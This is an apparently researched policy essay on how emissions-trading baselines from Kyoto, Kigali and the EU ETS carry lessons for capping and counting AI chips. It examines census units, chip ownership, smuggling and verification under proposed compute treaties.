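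The rule could not prevent a new surplus in countries whose emissions kept falling after 2010. Carbon Market Watch estimated in 2019 that the second period would add a net 1.7 billion allowances to the old surplus, nearly all of them in the EU. It estimated surpluses of 239 million for Ukraine and 376 million for Australia.

The decision also took a long time to become binding. By December 2019, too few countries had ratified the Doha amendment, so the limits on buying and using old allowances had not yet taken effect. The amendment entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it governed.

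### Old allowances under the Paris Agreement

The Doha decision neither cancelled the allowances in the reserves nor specified what would happen to them after 2020. By then the Paris Agreement, adopted in 2015, had replaced Kyoto-style allocations with targets that each country sets for itself. Countries receive no assigned amounts under the Paris Agreement, so the old allowances had no obvious use there.

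The argument was about whether a country can keep its AAUs after the treaty's limits expire. It can if they are property, but if they are only units for measuring whether a country has met its Kyoto target, they have no use outside Kyoto. Carbon Market Watch wrote in 2019 that most experts and governments held the second view. Australia, whose emissions were still rising, had made clear that it intended to count its surplus towards its Paris target.

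Australia's government said in December 2020 that it would not need its surplus Kyoto allowances to meet its 2030 target under the Paris Agreement. In November 2021, at the climate talks in Glasgow, governments adopted rules for trade under the agreement that cover only emission cuts made from 2021 onwards. Countries therefore cannot sell each other allowances from 2008–2012 to meet Paris targets, although they can use some older credits from projects in developing countries.

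Five EU countries had already decided to cancel part of their surplus, but Russia and Ukraine held most of what remained in 2019. Those allowances are now worthless for most purposes.

A surplus can arise under Paris as well, even though the agreement has no common baseline. A country that sets its target above what it would have emitted anyway can beat the target without effort, and may then be able to sell the difference. Carbon Market Watch put the total surplus for 2021–2030 at 18.7 to 28.3 billion tonnes, using estimates that compare each country's target with its expected emissions. The low figure pairs the strictest reading of each target with the highest emissions forecast, and the high figure does the reverse. On these estimates, between 50 and 73 countries had a surplus, and Russia had the largest, at about a fifth of the total.

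## Do countries and firms change their behaviour to raise a future baseline?

A past baseline can go out of date, as Russia's did, but nobody can change how much they emitted that year. Negotiators adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, so no government could raise its 1990 baseline by burning more coal. Countries could only change their baselines by choosing an earlier year, as Poland and Hungary did, or by revising their estimates, as Russia did. A future baseline is more up to date when the cap begins, but it gives everyone who expects it a reason to emit more until the date passes.

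Firms change their behaviour to raise a future baseline when the reward is large and fairly certain. The best measurement comes from European cement plants. Evidence from other schemes is weaker or suggests lobbying instead.

### What an extra tonne is worth

Suppose a reference period lasts $n$ years and each later year's allowance is a share $a_t$ of the baseline. One extra tonne in the reference period raises the baseline by $1/n$ of a tonne. Over the life of the scheme, the holder gains

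$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t a_t$$

allowances. If Kyoto had used a single future base year, Russia would have gained five allowances for every extra tonne it emitted in that year.

The extra tonne pays if

$$q\,p\,G > c$$

where $p$ is the price of an allowance, $c$ is the net cost of producing the extra tonne, and $q$ is the chance that the rule takes effect in the form the holder expects. Averaging over several years lowers $G$, and doubt about the rule lowers $q$. The same incentive discourages early cuts, because they lower the baseline.

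The schemes below gave holders different amounts of room to act.

| Scheme | Rules adopted | Reference period | What holders could still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| US sulphur permits | 1990 | Average of 1985–1987 | Nothing |
| RECLAIM, Los Angeles | 1993 | Best year from 1989 to 1992 | Which past year counted |
| US Pacific groundfish quotas | 2010 | Mainly 1994–2003 | Catches, until a warning in 2003 |
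| Kigali Amendment, most developing countries | 2016 | Average of 2020–2022 | Output and imports |
| EU carbon permits, 2013–2020 | 2011 | 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, then a yearly check | Output, every year |

### Sulphur permits and Los Angeles smog

The US acid rain programme gave power stations free permits to emit sulphur dioxide. In its first phase, which began in 1995, a plant's basic allocation was 2.5 pounds of sulphur dioxide for every million British thermal units of fuel it burnt in an average year in 1985–1987. A plant that burnt 50 trillion British thermal units a year therefore got permits for 62,500 tons. The rate was the same for every plant, so burning dirtier coal did not bring a larger allocation.

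The three baseline years were over when Congress passed the law in 1990, so no plant could raise its baseline by burning more coal. Power companies instead competed in Congress for larger allocations. Joskow and Schmalensee (1998), in *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy*, compared the final allocation with a benchmark and found clear signs of rent-seeking, the pursuit of income through political favours. But they concluded that the bargaining was more complex than simple models suggest.

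*Lobbying for Emissions Allowances* measured political influence by campaign contributions and found that the interests of power companies' shareholders affected who received permits. Contributions are a rough measure, since companies may give most to politicians who already agree with them. The law itself favoured plants in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio with an extra 200,000 permits a year, about 2 per cent of the 8.74 million tons allocated for 1995.

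Regulators in Los Angeles also used past years, but let firms choose among them. The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) capped nitrogen and sulphur oxides from the area's largest industrial sites. The regulator adopted it in October 1993 and based each site's starting allocation on its busiest year between 1989 and 1992. A recession had hit southern California, and this rule kept a bad year from lowering a firm's baseline.

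Letting every firm use its highest-emitting year makes total allowances larger than emissions in any single year. Suppose one refinery emitted 100 tons in 1989 and 80 in 1992, while another emitted 70 and then 100. Together they emitted 170 tons in 1989 and 180 in 1992, but would receive allowances for 200.

In 1994 RECLAIM issued roughly 40,000 tons of nitrogen oxide allowances, and firms emitted about 25,000 tons. The choice of baseline year accounts for only part of that gap, because the recession would have left firms with spare allowances under most earlier baselines. Some industries also received more than the general formula implied. The cap fell each year until it reached the level of emissions around 2000, when California's electricity crisis created a shortage of allowances and their price rose about tenfold.

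### Fishing for quota

Many fishery managers divide the permitted catch into transferable shares and base each boat's share on its past catches. Discussion of quotas often starts years before the rules take effect, so a skipper who expects quotas can gain by landing more fish first. To discourage this, US fishery managers announce a "control date" and warn that catches after it may not count towards a boat's share.

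For the trawl fishery off the US Pacific coast, the control date was November 2003. The quotas began in 2011 and were based mainly on catches from 1994 to 2003. Some companies that had built up their share of the whiting catch after 2003 sued, because the old dates left out their recent fishing. In 2011 a judge ordered the government to reconsider. The government kept the dates, partly to avoid rewarding people who had ignored the warning, and an appeals court upheld them in 2016.

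The control date shows that managers worried about a rush, but it doesn't show how large the rush would have been. A witness told the Canadian parliament's fisheries committee (openparliament.ca) that they could not recall anyone investing in a bigger boat to win a bigger quota share, and thought it would be too risky. In terms of the condition above, $q$ was too low to justify the expense.

This is one person's memory, and in some fisheries extra effort would have been hard to see. The witness said the last competitive seasons on Canada's west coast lasted nine days for halibut and fourteen for black cod. Boats in such short seasons were already catching as much as they could.

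### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment is the clearest case of a treaty with a future baseline. Governments agreed this amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, in October 2016 to cut the use of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerant gases that strongly warm the climate. The baseline years for rich countries, 2011 to 2013, had already passed, but those for most developing countries were 2020 to 2022. A smaller group that includes India has a baseline of 2024 to 2026, a period that has not yet ended.

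Negotiators were still disputing these dates in the last days of the talks. *28th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2016), an appeal from the Indian research group Centre for Science and Environment, accused rich countries of "quibbling" over the dates.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16*, published by the UN office that runs the treaty, describes the rule for the countries with a 2020–2022 baseline:

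$$B = \frac{C_{2020} + C_{2021} + C_{2022}}{3} + 0.65\,H$$

$C$ is a country's HFC consumption in each year, and $H$ is its baseline for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the older refrigerants that HFCs were replacing. The second term left room for countries to switch from HCFCs to HFCs.

Consumption may not exceed $B$ from 2024, and the limit falls to 90 per cent of $B$ in 2029 and 70 per cent in 2035. One extra tonne in the reference period therefore raises total permitted consumption through 2034 by $(5 \times 1 + 6 \times 0.9)/3$, or about 3.5 tonnes.

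A factory gains from raising a future baseline only if its government divides the national limit according to each factory's record. Chinese producers expected their government to do this. China had set production quotas for an HCFC called R22 since 2013, and producers had seen the price rise when supply became scarce. According to CCR's *A transformation from the second generation to the third generation* (2020), an article in a Chinese trade journal, some producers hurried to finish HFC plants before 2020 so they could compete for larger quotas.

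In 2019 Chinese companies added capacity to make 80,000 tonnes a year of R32, 60,000 of R125 and 30,000 of R134a, three common HFCs. The total equals almost two-thirds of that year's R22 quota. Ordinary demand explains some of the building, since exports of R32 were rising. It explains the R125 plants less well, because R125 exports fell sharply that year.

Capacity figures don't show how much firms produced, however. Analysts of the Chinese industry expected production of R32 and R125 to fall in 2023, the first year after the reference period, which is consistent with firms temporarily raising output to get larger quotas. They also expected production to stay above the 2020–2022 average, which suggests that much of the output met real demand.

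The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, calculated in *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* that China's 2023 consumption was 769.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 85 per cent of its limit. China could therefore have consumed about 18 per cent more without exceeding the limit. This gap does not show whether firms inflated the baseline, because the baseline's HCFC term would have left spare room even if they had not.

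Figures from other developing countries have the same problem. EIA (2025) reviewed eleven countries' plans for cutting HFCs and found that several had reported unusually large yearly increases in consumption during the reference period, but it did not establish the cause. If countries had raised consumption only to get a larger baseline, consumption should have dropped afterwards. In 2024 it was 6 to 21 per cent below the 2020–2022 average in five of the countries but above it in the other six, and the combined consumption of all eleven was 11 per cent higher.

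The HCFC term made a larger and more certain difference, accounting for 28 per cent of the eleven countries' combined baseline. EIA also found that developing countries' actual HCFC consumption in 2020–2022 averaged only 41 per cent of the old baseline, so the 65 per cent in the formula overstated how much they still had to replace. Of the 73 plans that the treaty's fund had approved, 61 allow more HFC use in 2029 than the country's reported average for 2020–2022.

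This resembles the "safety margin" that negotiators gave Russia and Ukraine. The Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026) shows that the combined 2025 consumption of 104 developing countries, excluding China, was 22 per cent below their baselines. If the HCFC term is as large for them as for the eleven, it could explain the whole gap without any deliberate increase in the reference years.

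Reporting errors make a deliberate increase even harder to detect. Four countries that had reported too much HFC consumption for 2024 later corrected their figures, and all four ended up within their limits. Uganda's figure fell by 62 per cent, Mozambique's by 45 and Namibia's by 35. Eritrea's fell by only 21 tonnes, from 17 tonnes above its limit to 4 below. There is no evidence that any of these corrections was dishonest, but similar errors in the reference years would have changed the baselines.

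Four countries have asked to revise their baselines. Somalia's request would raise its baseline by 16 per cent, though EIA notes that the government has agreed to keep its existing target for 2029.

Figures for past reference years can also be revised. Ravindran and Aggarwal (2021), in *Kigali Amendment*, point out that the treaty accepts "best possible estimates" where data are missing, and they worry that rich countries could overestimate their 2011–2013 use. As a warning, they cite the US government's proposed production baseline, which was 157 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent above actual production in 2019. That comparison is weak evidence of inflation, because production may have fallen since 2013 and the baseline formula adds an amount for older gases.

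A recent reference period can also include an unusually bad year. Eight countries, including Cuba, Rwanda and Mongolia, used less HFC during the Covid pandemic than in 2018–2019, which left them with baselines below what they needed. The treaty's members postponed any review of these countries' compliance until figures for 2026 are available, but did not recalculate the baselines. Mongolia's consumption in 2025 was 19 per cent above its limit.

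### Europe's moving baseline

Some schemes use updating, in which the regulator keeps recalculating each holder's free allocation from its recent emissions or output instead of fixing a baseline. If emitting one more tonne now brings a firm $\beta$ extra permits later, and the permit price $p$ stays the same, the tonne costs the firm only $p(1-\beta)$. At a price of €20 and a $\beta$ of one half, the cost is €10, so the firm will not spend €15 to cut a tonne.

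The EU's emissions trading system used a partial version of updating from 2013 to 2020. A factory's free permits depended on its output in 2005–2008 or 2009–2010, whichever was higher, multiplied by a standard emission rate for its product. The regulator checked output every year, and if it had fallen by at least half from the reference period, the factory lost half of its permits for the following year. Larger falls led to larger cuts in permits.

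This created a large reward for keeping output just above half its reference level. For example, a cement plant that made 1 million tonnes of clinker, the main ingredient of cement, in its reference period would have a full allocation of about 766,000 permits. If it made 490,000 tonnes in 2012, it would get 383,000 permits for 2013, but with slightly more than 500,000 tonnes it would get all 766,000. At the 2012 price of about €7 a permit, the extra 10,000 tonnes would earn it €2.7 million in permits, or about €270 a tonne, several times the price of clinker.

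The economist Frédéric Branger and three colleagues found that cement plants kept production above the rule's thresholds when it would otherwise have fallen below them. They estimated in 2015 that the rule had added roughly 6 million tonnes of clinker in 2012, about 5 per cent of EU production.

This is stronger evidence than anything available for Kigali. The thresholds applied at exact levels of output, and Branger and colleagues could compare plants' behaviour with earlier years without them. Their total still depends on estimating what each plant would have made without the rule, and it covers one industry in one year. Since 2021 the EU has adjusted a plant's permit allocation whenever its two-year average output changes by more than 15 per cent, which makes the steps smaller but ties permits more closely to output.

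### Buying chips before a deadline

Nobody has yet set a reference date for AI chips, so there is no direct evidence of how buyers would respond to one. The nearest evidence comes from US and Dutch export controls, because Chinese buyers sometimes had months of warning before a ban.

The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 of Nvidia's A800 chips for delivery that year, at a cost of $1 billion, and another $4 billion of chips for delivery in 2024. Nvidia had designed the A800 to comply with the existing US limits, and the companies feared that Washington would tighten them.

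Measured by 8-bit speed, an A800 equals about 0.32 H100e, so the 100,000 chips amount to roughly 32,000 H100e. On 17 October 2023 the US government announced tighter rules that would take effect in 30 days, but within a week it told Nvidia that they applied immediately. The ban therefore covered the chips due in 2024.

Chinese companies placed even larger orders for the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia then designed for China. The technology news site The Information reported that they had ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. At the reported price of $12,000 to $15,000 each, that is 1.1 to 1.3 million chips, or 160,000 to 200,000 H100e.

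On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter up to then, so most of the reported orders had not turned into revenue. Buyers feared a ban, but demand was also growing for chips to run a popular AI model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released in January.

Sales of chip-making machines to China rose even faster before an export deadline. The Dutch government published a licence requirement for some of ASML's advanced lithography machines on 30 June 2023, but ASML could still ship most orders until the end of the year. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter to 24 in the second and 46 in the third, and the value of sales to China rose from about €0.4 billion in the first quarter to €2.4 billion in the third. But ASML explained that it was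 filling old Chinese orders because other customers had delayed theirs, so the deadline cannot explain the whole rise.

These cases show that large buyers can place billions of dollars of orders within months, sometimes before a government has announced anything. They don't show how buyers would respond to a baseline, because Chinese companies wanted the chips they expected to lose access to, and no future allocation depended on how many they held.

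A baseline would give firms a second reason to buy chips. Suppose a government announces that it will count chips in a year's time and give each holder one permanent permit per chip. A firm that had planned to buy a $30,000 chip a year after the count could buy it just before the count instead. Borrowing the money for the extra year at 8 per cent costs $2,400. If a permit is later worth $10,000, buying early leaves the firm $7,600 better off, even if it doesn't use the chip during that year. The gain would be smaller if the chips on sale a year after the count were much better for the same price, and it would disappear if the firm doubted that the cap would happen.

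Supply would limit the rush. Nvidia could redirect chips to Chinese buyers because they were a small part of its market. But a worldwide reference date would make every buyer want more chips at the same time, and manufacturers cannot expand production much in a few months. Much of the extra spending would probably go to higher prices, and the firms with the most money would get the chips.

The government could avoid this by choosing a baseline date earlier than its first public discussion of the cap, as the fishery managers did. It would then need reliable records of who held which chips on that date, when nobody had a legal duty to count them.

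## What would a census of AI chips have to count?

A compute baseline would need an installed-base census, a count of the AI chips that exist on a given date and who holds them. Under Kyoto, countries used national inventories of the greenhouse gases released on their own territory. For chips, governments would have to agree on a unit, on what makes someone a chip's holder, and on when a chip starts to count. Each choice would give some holders more allowances and others fewer.

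In existing proposals, the purpose of a census is monitoring, not sharing out allowances. The definitions and estimates below come from published work, but the conclusions about who would gain are inferences from them.

### Chips, computing capacity or electricity

Counting chips is the simplest method, but it favours whoever holds weaker chips. The table shows four ways to divide a baseline, based on Nvidia's specifications, if one firm has 100,000 H100s and another has 100,000 H20s, a chip Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules.

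| Unit | H100 firm | H20 firm | H20 firm's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 50% |
| H100e | 100,000 | 15,000 | 13% |
| Chip power | 70 MW | 40 MW | 36% |
| Memory | 8.0 million GB | 9.6 million GB | 55% |

If each permit covered one chip of any kind, the second firm could also replace each H20 with an H100 and have nearly seven times the computing capacity under the same cap.

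The H100e avoids this problem by weighting each chip by its peak 8-bit speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The gap between the number of chips and the number of H100e grows as chips improve. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined capacity doubled.

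A peak rate measures what a chip could do under ideal conditions. By rated speed, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) cautions that these ratings may not reflect real performance. If Huawei's chips fall further short of their ratings than Nvidia's do, a baseline in H100e would give their owners too many allowances. The unit also ignores memory, which limits how fast a chip can run a large model. The H20 has more memory than the H100, so it runs large models better than its rating of 0.15 H100e suggests.

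If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies a 2025 book by the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses a different definition from Epoch's. It multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 990 times 16, or 15,840 in the draft's units. A chip that runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones gets the same score at either precision.

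The two definitions differ on chips that can't do 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch uses their 16-bit speed instead. If it still divides by the H100's 8-bit speed, as its description implies, a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits counts as half an H100e. The MIRI draft counts the same chip as one H100e, so its owner would get twice the baseline for it that Epoch's definition would give.

Kyoto's members had a similar problem with greenhouse gases and settled it by adopting one table of conversion factors. According to Victor and colleagues, methane made up 18 per cent of Russia's reported 1990 emissions, so Russia's baseline depended partly on how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a tonne of methane counted as.

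Electricity is easier to measure from outside, since utilities already meter it. But a baseline in megawatts would reward inefficient chips, as the H20 firm's 36 per cent share shows. Governments would also have to decide whether to count power for the chips alone or for the whole data centre. Epoch uses the chips' rated maximum, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice that because of cooling and other equipment. If the baseline used the building's total, a firm with wasteful cooling would receive more allowances than a rival with the same chips.

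### The owner, the user or the host country

Epoch counts chips by owner, which is often not the company that uses them. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, rent nearly all their computing capacity. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. If allowances went to chip owners, these two developers would get almost none and would depend on their cloud providers for allowances as well as chips.

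If allowances went to the users of chips, someone would have to decide how much of a cloud company's capacity each customer used on the reference date. Microsoft's chips serve OpenAI, thousands of other customers and Microsoft itself, and Epoch can't tell which use takes the most computing capacity at the big cloud companies. The census would also have to stop a cloud company and its customer from both claiming the same chip, or the allowances would cover more chips than existed.

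Kyoto's inventories assigned emissions to the country where they occurred, so the nearest equivalent is to count chips by host country. A case from Malaysia shows how much depends on which country the chips are assigned to. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew there with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in local data centres (Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives to evade U.S. chip restrictions*, the Chinese company had previously rented the servers through a subsidiary registered in Singapore, and the Malaysian data-centre company then asked it to register locally.

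A census by host country would assign these chips to Malaysia. A census by user would assign them to China, but if it went only by who signed the contract, it would have assigned them to Singapore under the earlier arrangement. A census by owner could assign them to yet another country if a foreign cloud company owned the servers.

The choice matters for China as a whole. By Epoch's ownership count, Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that about 10 per cent of the capacity added since 2022 ended up in China. The periods and methods differ, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the definition alone, but negotiators on each side would have reason to prefer one figure over the other.

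Counts by location are also less complete than counts by owner. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owning company. It had identified the buildings housing just 15 per cent, though it looked only for large facilities.

Koopmanschap and Barten describe these figures as numbers of chips, but they are almost certainly H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch estimates that Google's 5 million H100e are about a quarter of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100e. If specialists can confuse the units when summarising a single dataset, governments compiling their own returns probably will too.

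### Ordered, delivered, installed or running

Epoch's figures come mostly from the sales that chip companies report. Those companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers rather than the company that will use the chips. Installation takes further weeks or months, so the figures can include chips that aren't yet running. They exclude unsold stock held by Nvidia and other makers. For some data centres, such as xAI's Colossus, Epoch instead counts the capacity in operation.

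These delays matter because the stock of chips is growing fast. According to Epoch, the computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the stock grows at that rate, it expands by 26 per cent in three months ($2.5^{1/4} = 1.26$). With a three-month gap between delivery and operation, a census of running chips would count about a fifth less capacity than a census of delivered chips.

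Basing allowances on chips delivered would favour companies that buy chips before their buildings are ready. Basing them on chips running would favour companies that already have power and cooling, and would penalise a company waiting for a grid connection. Basing them on orders would favour the firms with the most money. It would also create allowances for chips that never arrive, such as the $4 billion of Nvidia chips that Chinese companies had ordered for 2024 before US controls blocked them.

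A company's chip count can differ widely between two of these stages. Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) treats the missing 50,000 as possible smuggling, with wide uncertainty. A baseline built from import records would credit Megaspeed with the missing chips too.

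### Shared, pledged and consumer chips

Outside investors and developers part-own some of xAI's data centres and will part-own Hyperion, which Meta is building. Epoch attributes the chips in such data centres to the technology company, without applying strict legal criteria, because it wants to know who controls them. Suppose an investor owns 80 per cent of a data centre with 100,000 H100e and a technology company uses all of it. A census by legal ownership would give the investor 80,000 allowances, whereas Epoch's approach would give all 100,000 to the technology company.

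Companies also borrow against their chips. The borrower still owns the chips, so they are simple to count, but governments would have to decide who gets the allowances if the borrower defaults. If the borrower keeps the allowances, the lender seizes chips that nobody may run without other allowances. If the allowances go with the chips, lenders would end up with those of the most indebted companies under the cap.

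A census has to set a cutoff for consumer hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, while the MIRI draft instead covers only clusters of more than 16 H100e. It defines a cluster as chips that are in the same place, linked by a fast connection or networked to work together. A cluster of two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay outside the register, and adding a third would bring in all 24 chips.

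The notes to the draft explain the threshold by what a small cluster can do. *If Anyone Builds It* calculates that 16 H100s running at half their peak speed would take 7.3 days to perform $10^{22}$ operations, the level above which the draft requires countries to report a training run, and two years to reach the prohibited level of $10^{24}$. In mid-2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few hobbyists would be affected. A university with 12 H100e would receive no allowances from a census with this threshold. That wouldn't hurt it as long as the cap also exempted small holdings, but if it later wanted 30 H100e, it would have to buy allowances to grow, while larger holders had received theirs free.

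### Smuggled chips

China's baseline would depend heavily on chips that reached it in breach of US export controls. In September 2026 Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Customs records of the same trade often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different rules for goods in transit, so the gap does not prove smuggling. But smuggling would explain the gap's direction. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has less reason to hide a shipment than the exporter who sent it. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as an alleged $2.5 billion scheme involving employees of the server maker Supermicro, it paid for roughly 180,000 H100e.

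Epoch's April 2026 report estimates the total across all routes in two ways and blends the results. One estimate starts with the nearly 300,000 H100e of chips reported as diverted or missing in indictments and the press, and scales them up on the assumption that investigators detect between 10 and 80 per cent of smuggling. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each probably handles. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100e by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

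Epoch's ownership count puts China's legally acquired capacity at about 1.12 million H100e. Including smuggled chips would raise China's baseline by 59 per cent in the central estimate, with a range of 26 to 143 per cent. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says its findings on diverted chips "almost certainly understate" the real volume. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat figures for Chinese computing capacity as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and information on China's infrastructure is scarce.

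Counting these chips would reward buyers for evading US law, which Washington would find hard to accept. Excluding them would leave perhaps a third of China's chips without allowances and give their owners a reason to keep them hidden. A census would also have to subtract the chips from the totals of the countries where export records place them. Otherwise Malaysia would receive allowances for servers running in China.

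### How treaty drafts would carry out the count

The MIRI draft would make the census a legal duty. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each country would have to find every covered cluster on its territory, move it into a declared facility and submit a register to a new international agency. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.

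Private companies could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Small clusters might have to move into larger buildings, and their owners would then use them remotely. These moves would change a baseline that gave allowances to data centre operators, but not one that gave them to chip owners. At present growth rates, the world's stock of chips would also grow by about a quarter between one register and the next, so a baseline taken from the second register would differ from one taken from the first.

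Broken and surplus chips would count as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. That makes sense for monitoring, since someone could repair a chip reported as broken. But if the same register became a baseline, owners would receive allowances for chips that no longer worked and could use those allowances for new chips. This would create a surplus like Russia's under Kyoto, though smaller, because Russia's allowances were based on 1990 emissions that had since fallen sharply.

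Governments could find the chips by requiring owners to report them, studying distributors' sales records and interviewing technicians who build data centres. The notes to the draft suggest starting with the largest sites, for example by giving those above 100,000 H100e ten days to register and those above 10,000 another thirty. They acknowledge that a staged process would give governments more time to hide chips.

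The draft provides challenge inspections for suspected sites. A majority of the agency's fifteen-member council would have to approve each one. The country would then have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Each country would face at most 20 inspections a year unless the council raised the limit. If all 20 uncovered a hidden site of 10,000 H100e, they would find 200,000 H100e in a year, less than a third of Epoch's central estimate for smuggled chips in China.

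Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. Their paper divides verification into keeping monitored chips under control, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. New chips are comparatively easy to track because a handful of companies make them and their key components. If that tracking works, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. But governments would take the baseline at the same time, so everyone's allowances would depend on the search for hidden chips, which is the least reliable part of verification.

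Larger sites are easier to find. A 10-megawatt facility, with about 10,000 H100e, usually has large cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test, software that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, but there were only four of those. At 1,000 H100e the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and at 100 the whole installation fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100e would escape detection if its owner tried to hide it.

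About a million chips worldwide, roughly 5 per cent of the total, have no known owner, according to one estimate based on public information. Intelligence agencies may know more.

Better tools would help later counts more than the first. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates customs analysis as usable now and a registry of individual chips as feasible in the near term. The review also describes software that could check a chip's location by timing its replies to trusted servers, since no signal travels faster than light. By one estimate, setting this up and running it for several years would cost under $1 million. Until something like it exists, a census would rely on compute figures that companies report themselves, as Ansari finds regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain do under current rules.

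### Compared with Kyoto's inventories

Kyoto's members accepted binding limits before they had complete figures. Ukraine promised to hold its emissions at the 1990 level, but had not reported an official estimate of that level when Victor and colleagues wrote their study. They used International Energy Agency data, which they thought could be wrong by as much as 10 per cent. Over the five-year period, an error of that size in carbon dioxide from fuel would change Ukraine's allowances by about 0.3 billion and Russia's by about 1.2 billion.

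The figures for Russian forests were much less reliable, and differed by about as much as the largest estimate of the surplus. Researchers disagreed even about whether the forests absorbed or released carbon. Russia reported that they had absorbed 107 million tonnes of carbon in 1990, while the most thorough independent study found that they released 69 million tonnes a year between 1988 and 1993. Victor and colleagues suggested limiting trade to emissions that countries could measure reliably, which at the time meant carbon dioxide from fossil fuels.

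The same advice for compute would mean giving allowances only for specialised AI chips in large data centres. Even then, China's total could be from 1.4 million to 2.7 million H100e, depending on how many chips smugglers brought in. That range is much wider than the 10 per cent for Soviet fuel use, though nobody disputes that the total is positive.

Most AI chips still exist and inspectors can count them, whereas nobody can go back and measure the gas that left a Ukrainian chimney in 1990. This advantage over emissions shrinks if governments choose a past date for the baseline. For example, Epoch's estimates of how the largest US companies divided Nvidia's chips among themselves are especially uncertain for the years before 2024.

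### Declaring too many chips or too few

Holders could gain from errors in either direction. Suppose each declared H100e earns $a$ permanent allowances worth $p$ each, and let $m$ be what a holder would pay to keep one H100e out of inspectors' sight. A holder that declares an H100e it doesn't have gains $ap$. One that hides an H100e it does have loses $a$ allowances but no longer needs one to cover that chip, so it gains

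$$(1-a)p + m$$

Both gains have to be set against the risk of getting caught.

Suppose an allowance is worth $10,000. If the cap requires a 20 per cent cut, $a$ is 0.8, so reporting an H100e that doesn't exist brings in $8,000, and hiding a real one saves $2,000 plus $m$. If the cap leaves room for growth and $a$ is 1.5, reporting a fictitious one brings in $15,000, and hiding a real one loses $5,000 before counting $m$. A generous cap therefore encourages exaggeration and discourages hiding, except by those who value secrecy more than the money they would lose.

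Cloud companies would mostly be tempted to declare too much. They have little reason to keep their chip counts secret, because their customers and shareholders already know roughly how many chips they have. A government with a military AI programme might value secrecy more than any number of allowances. A company with smuggled chips might too, because serial numbers could lead investigators back to the original buyer and everyone in between. An amnesty would make such companies more willing to declare their chips, but it would also reward the smuggling.

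False claims to hold chips are easier to catch than hidden chips. An inspector can ask to see a declared chip, and two holders can't both register the same serial number, but a hidden chip has to be found first. A census with good inspections would therefore probably undercount capacity, and the missing capacity would belong disproportionately to holders with a reason to hide it.

Governments could compare the declared total with the number of chips ever made, but public figures are too rough for this. Epoch's 90 per cent range for Google's own chips runs from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a difference larger than all the capacity that Chinese companies acquired legally. Manufacturers have exact production records, and a treaty could require them to hand these over. Even an exact production total would not expose a holder that declared 10,000 broken chips as working and hid 10,000 new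 ones of the same model. The totals would still match, and the holder would have 10,000 spare allowances and 10,000 unmonitored chips.

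## Could a compute cap create surplus allowances while compute is growing?

Kyoto's surplus arose because emissions in the former Soviet bloc collapsed after the baseline year. But AI compute is growing, and the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025. A holder that without a cap would have had three times as much compute as its allowances cover has no surplus. It can still gain a lot from free allowances, which are worth money even to a holder that needs more of them.

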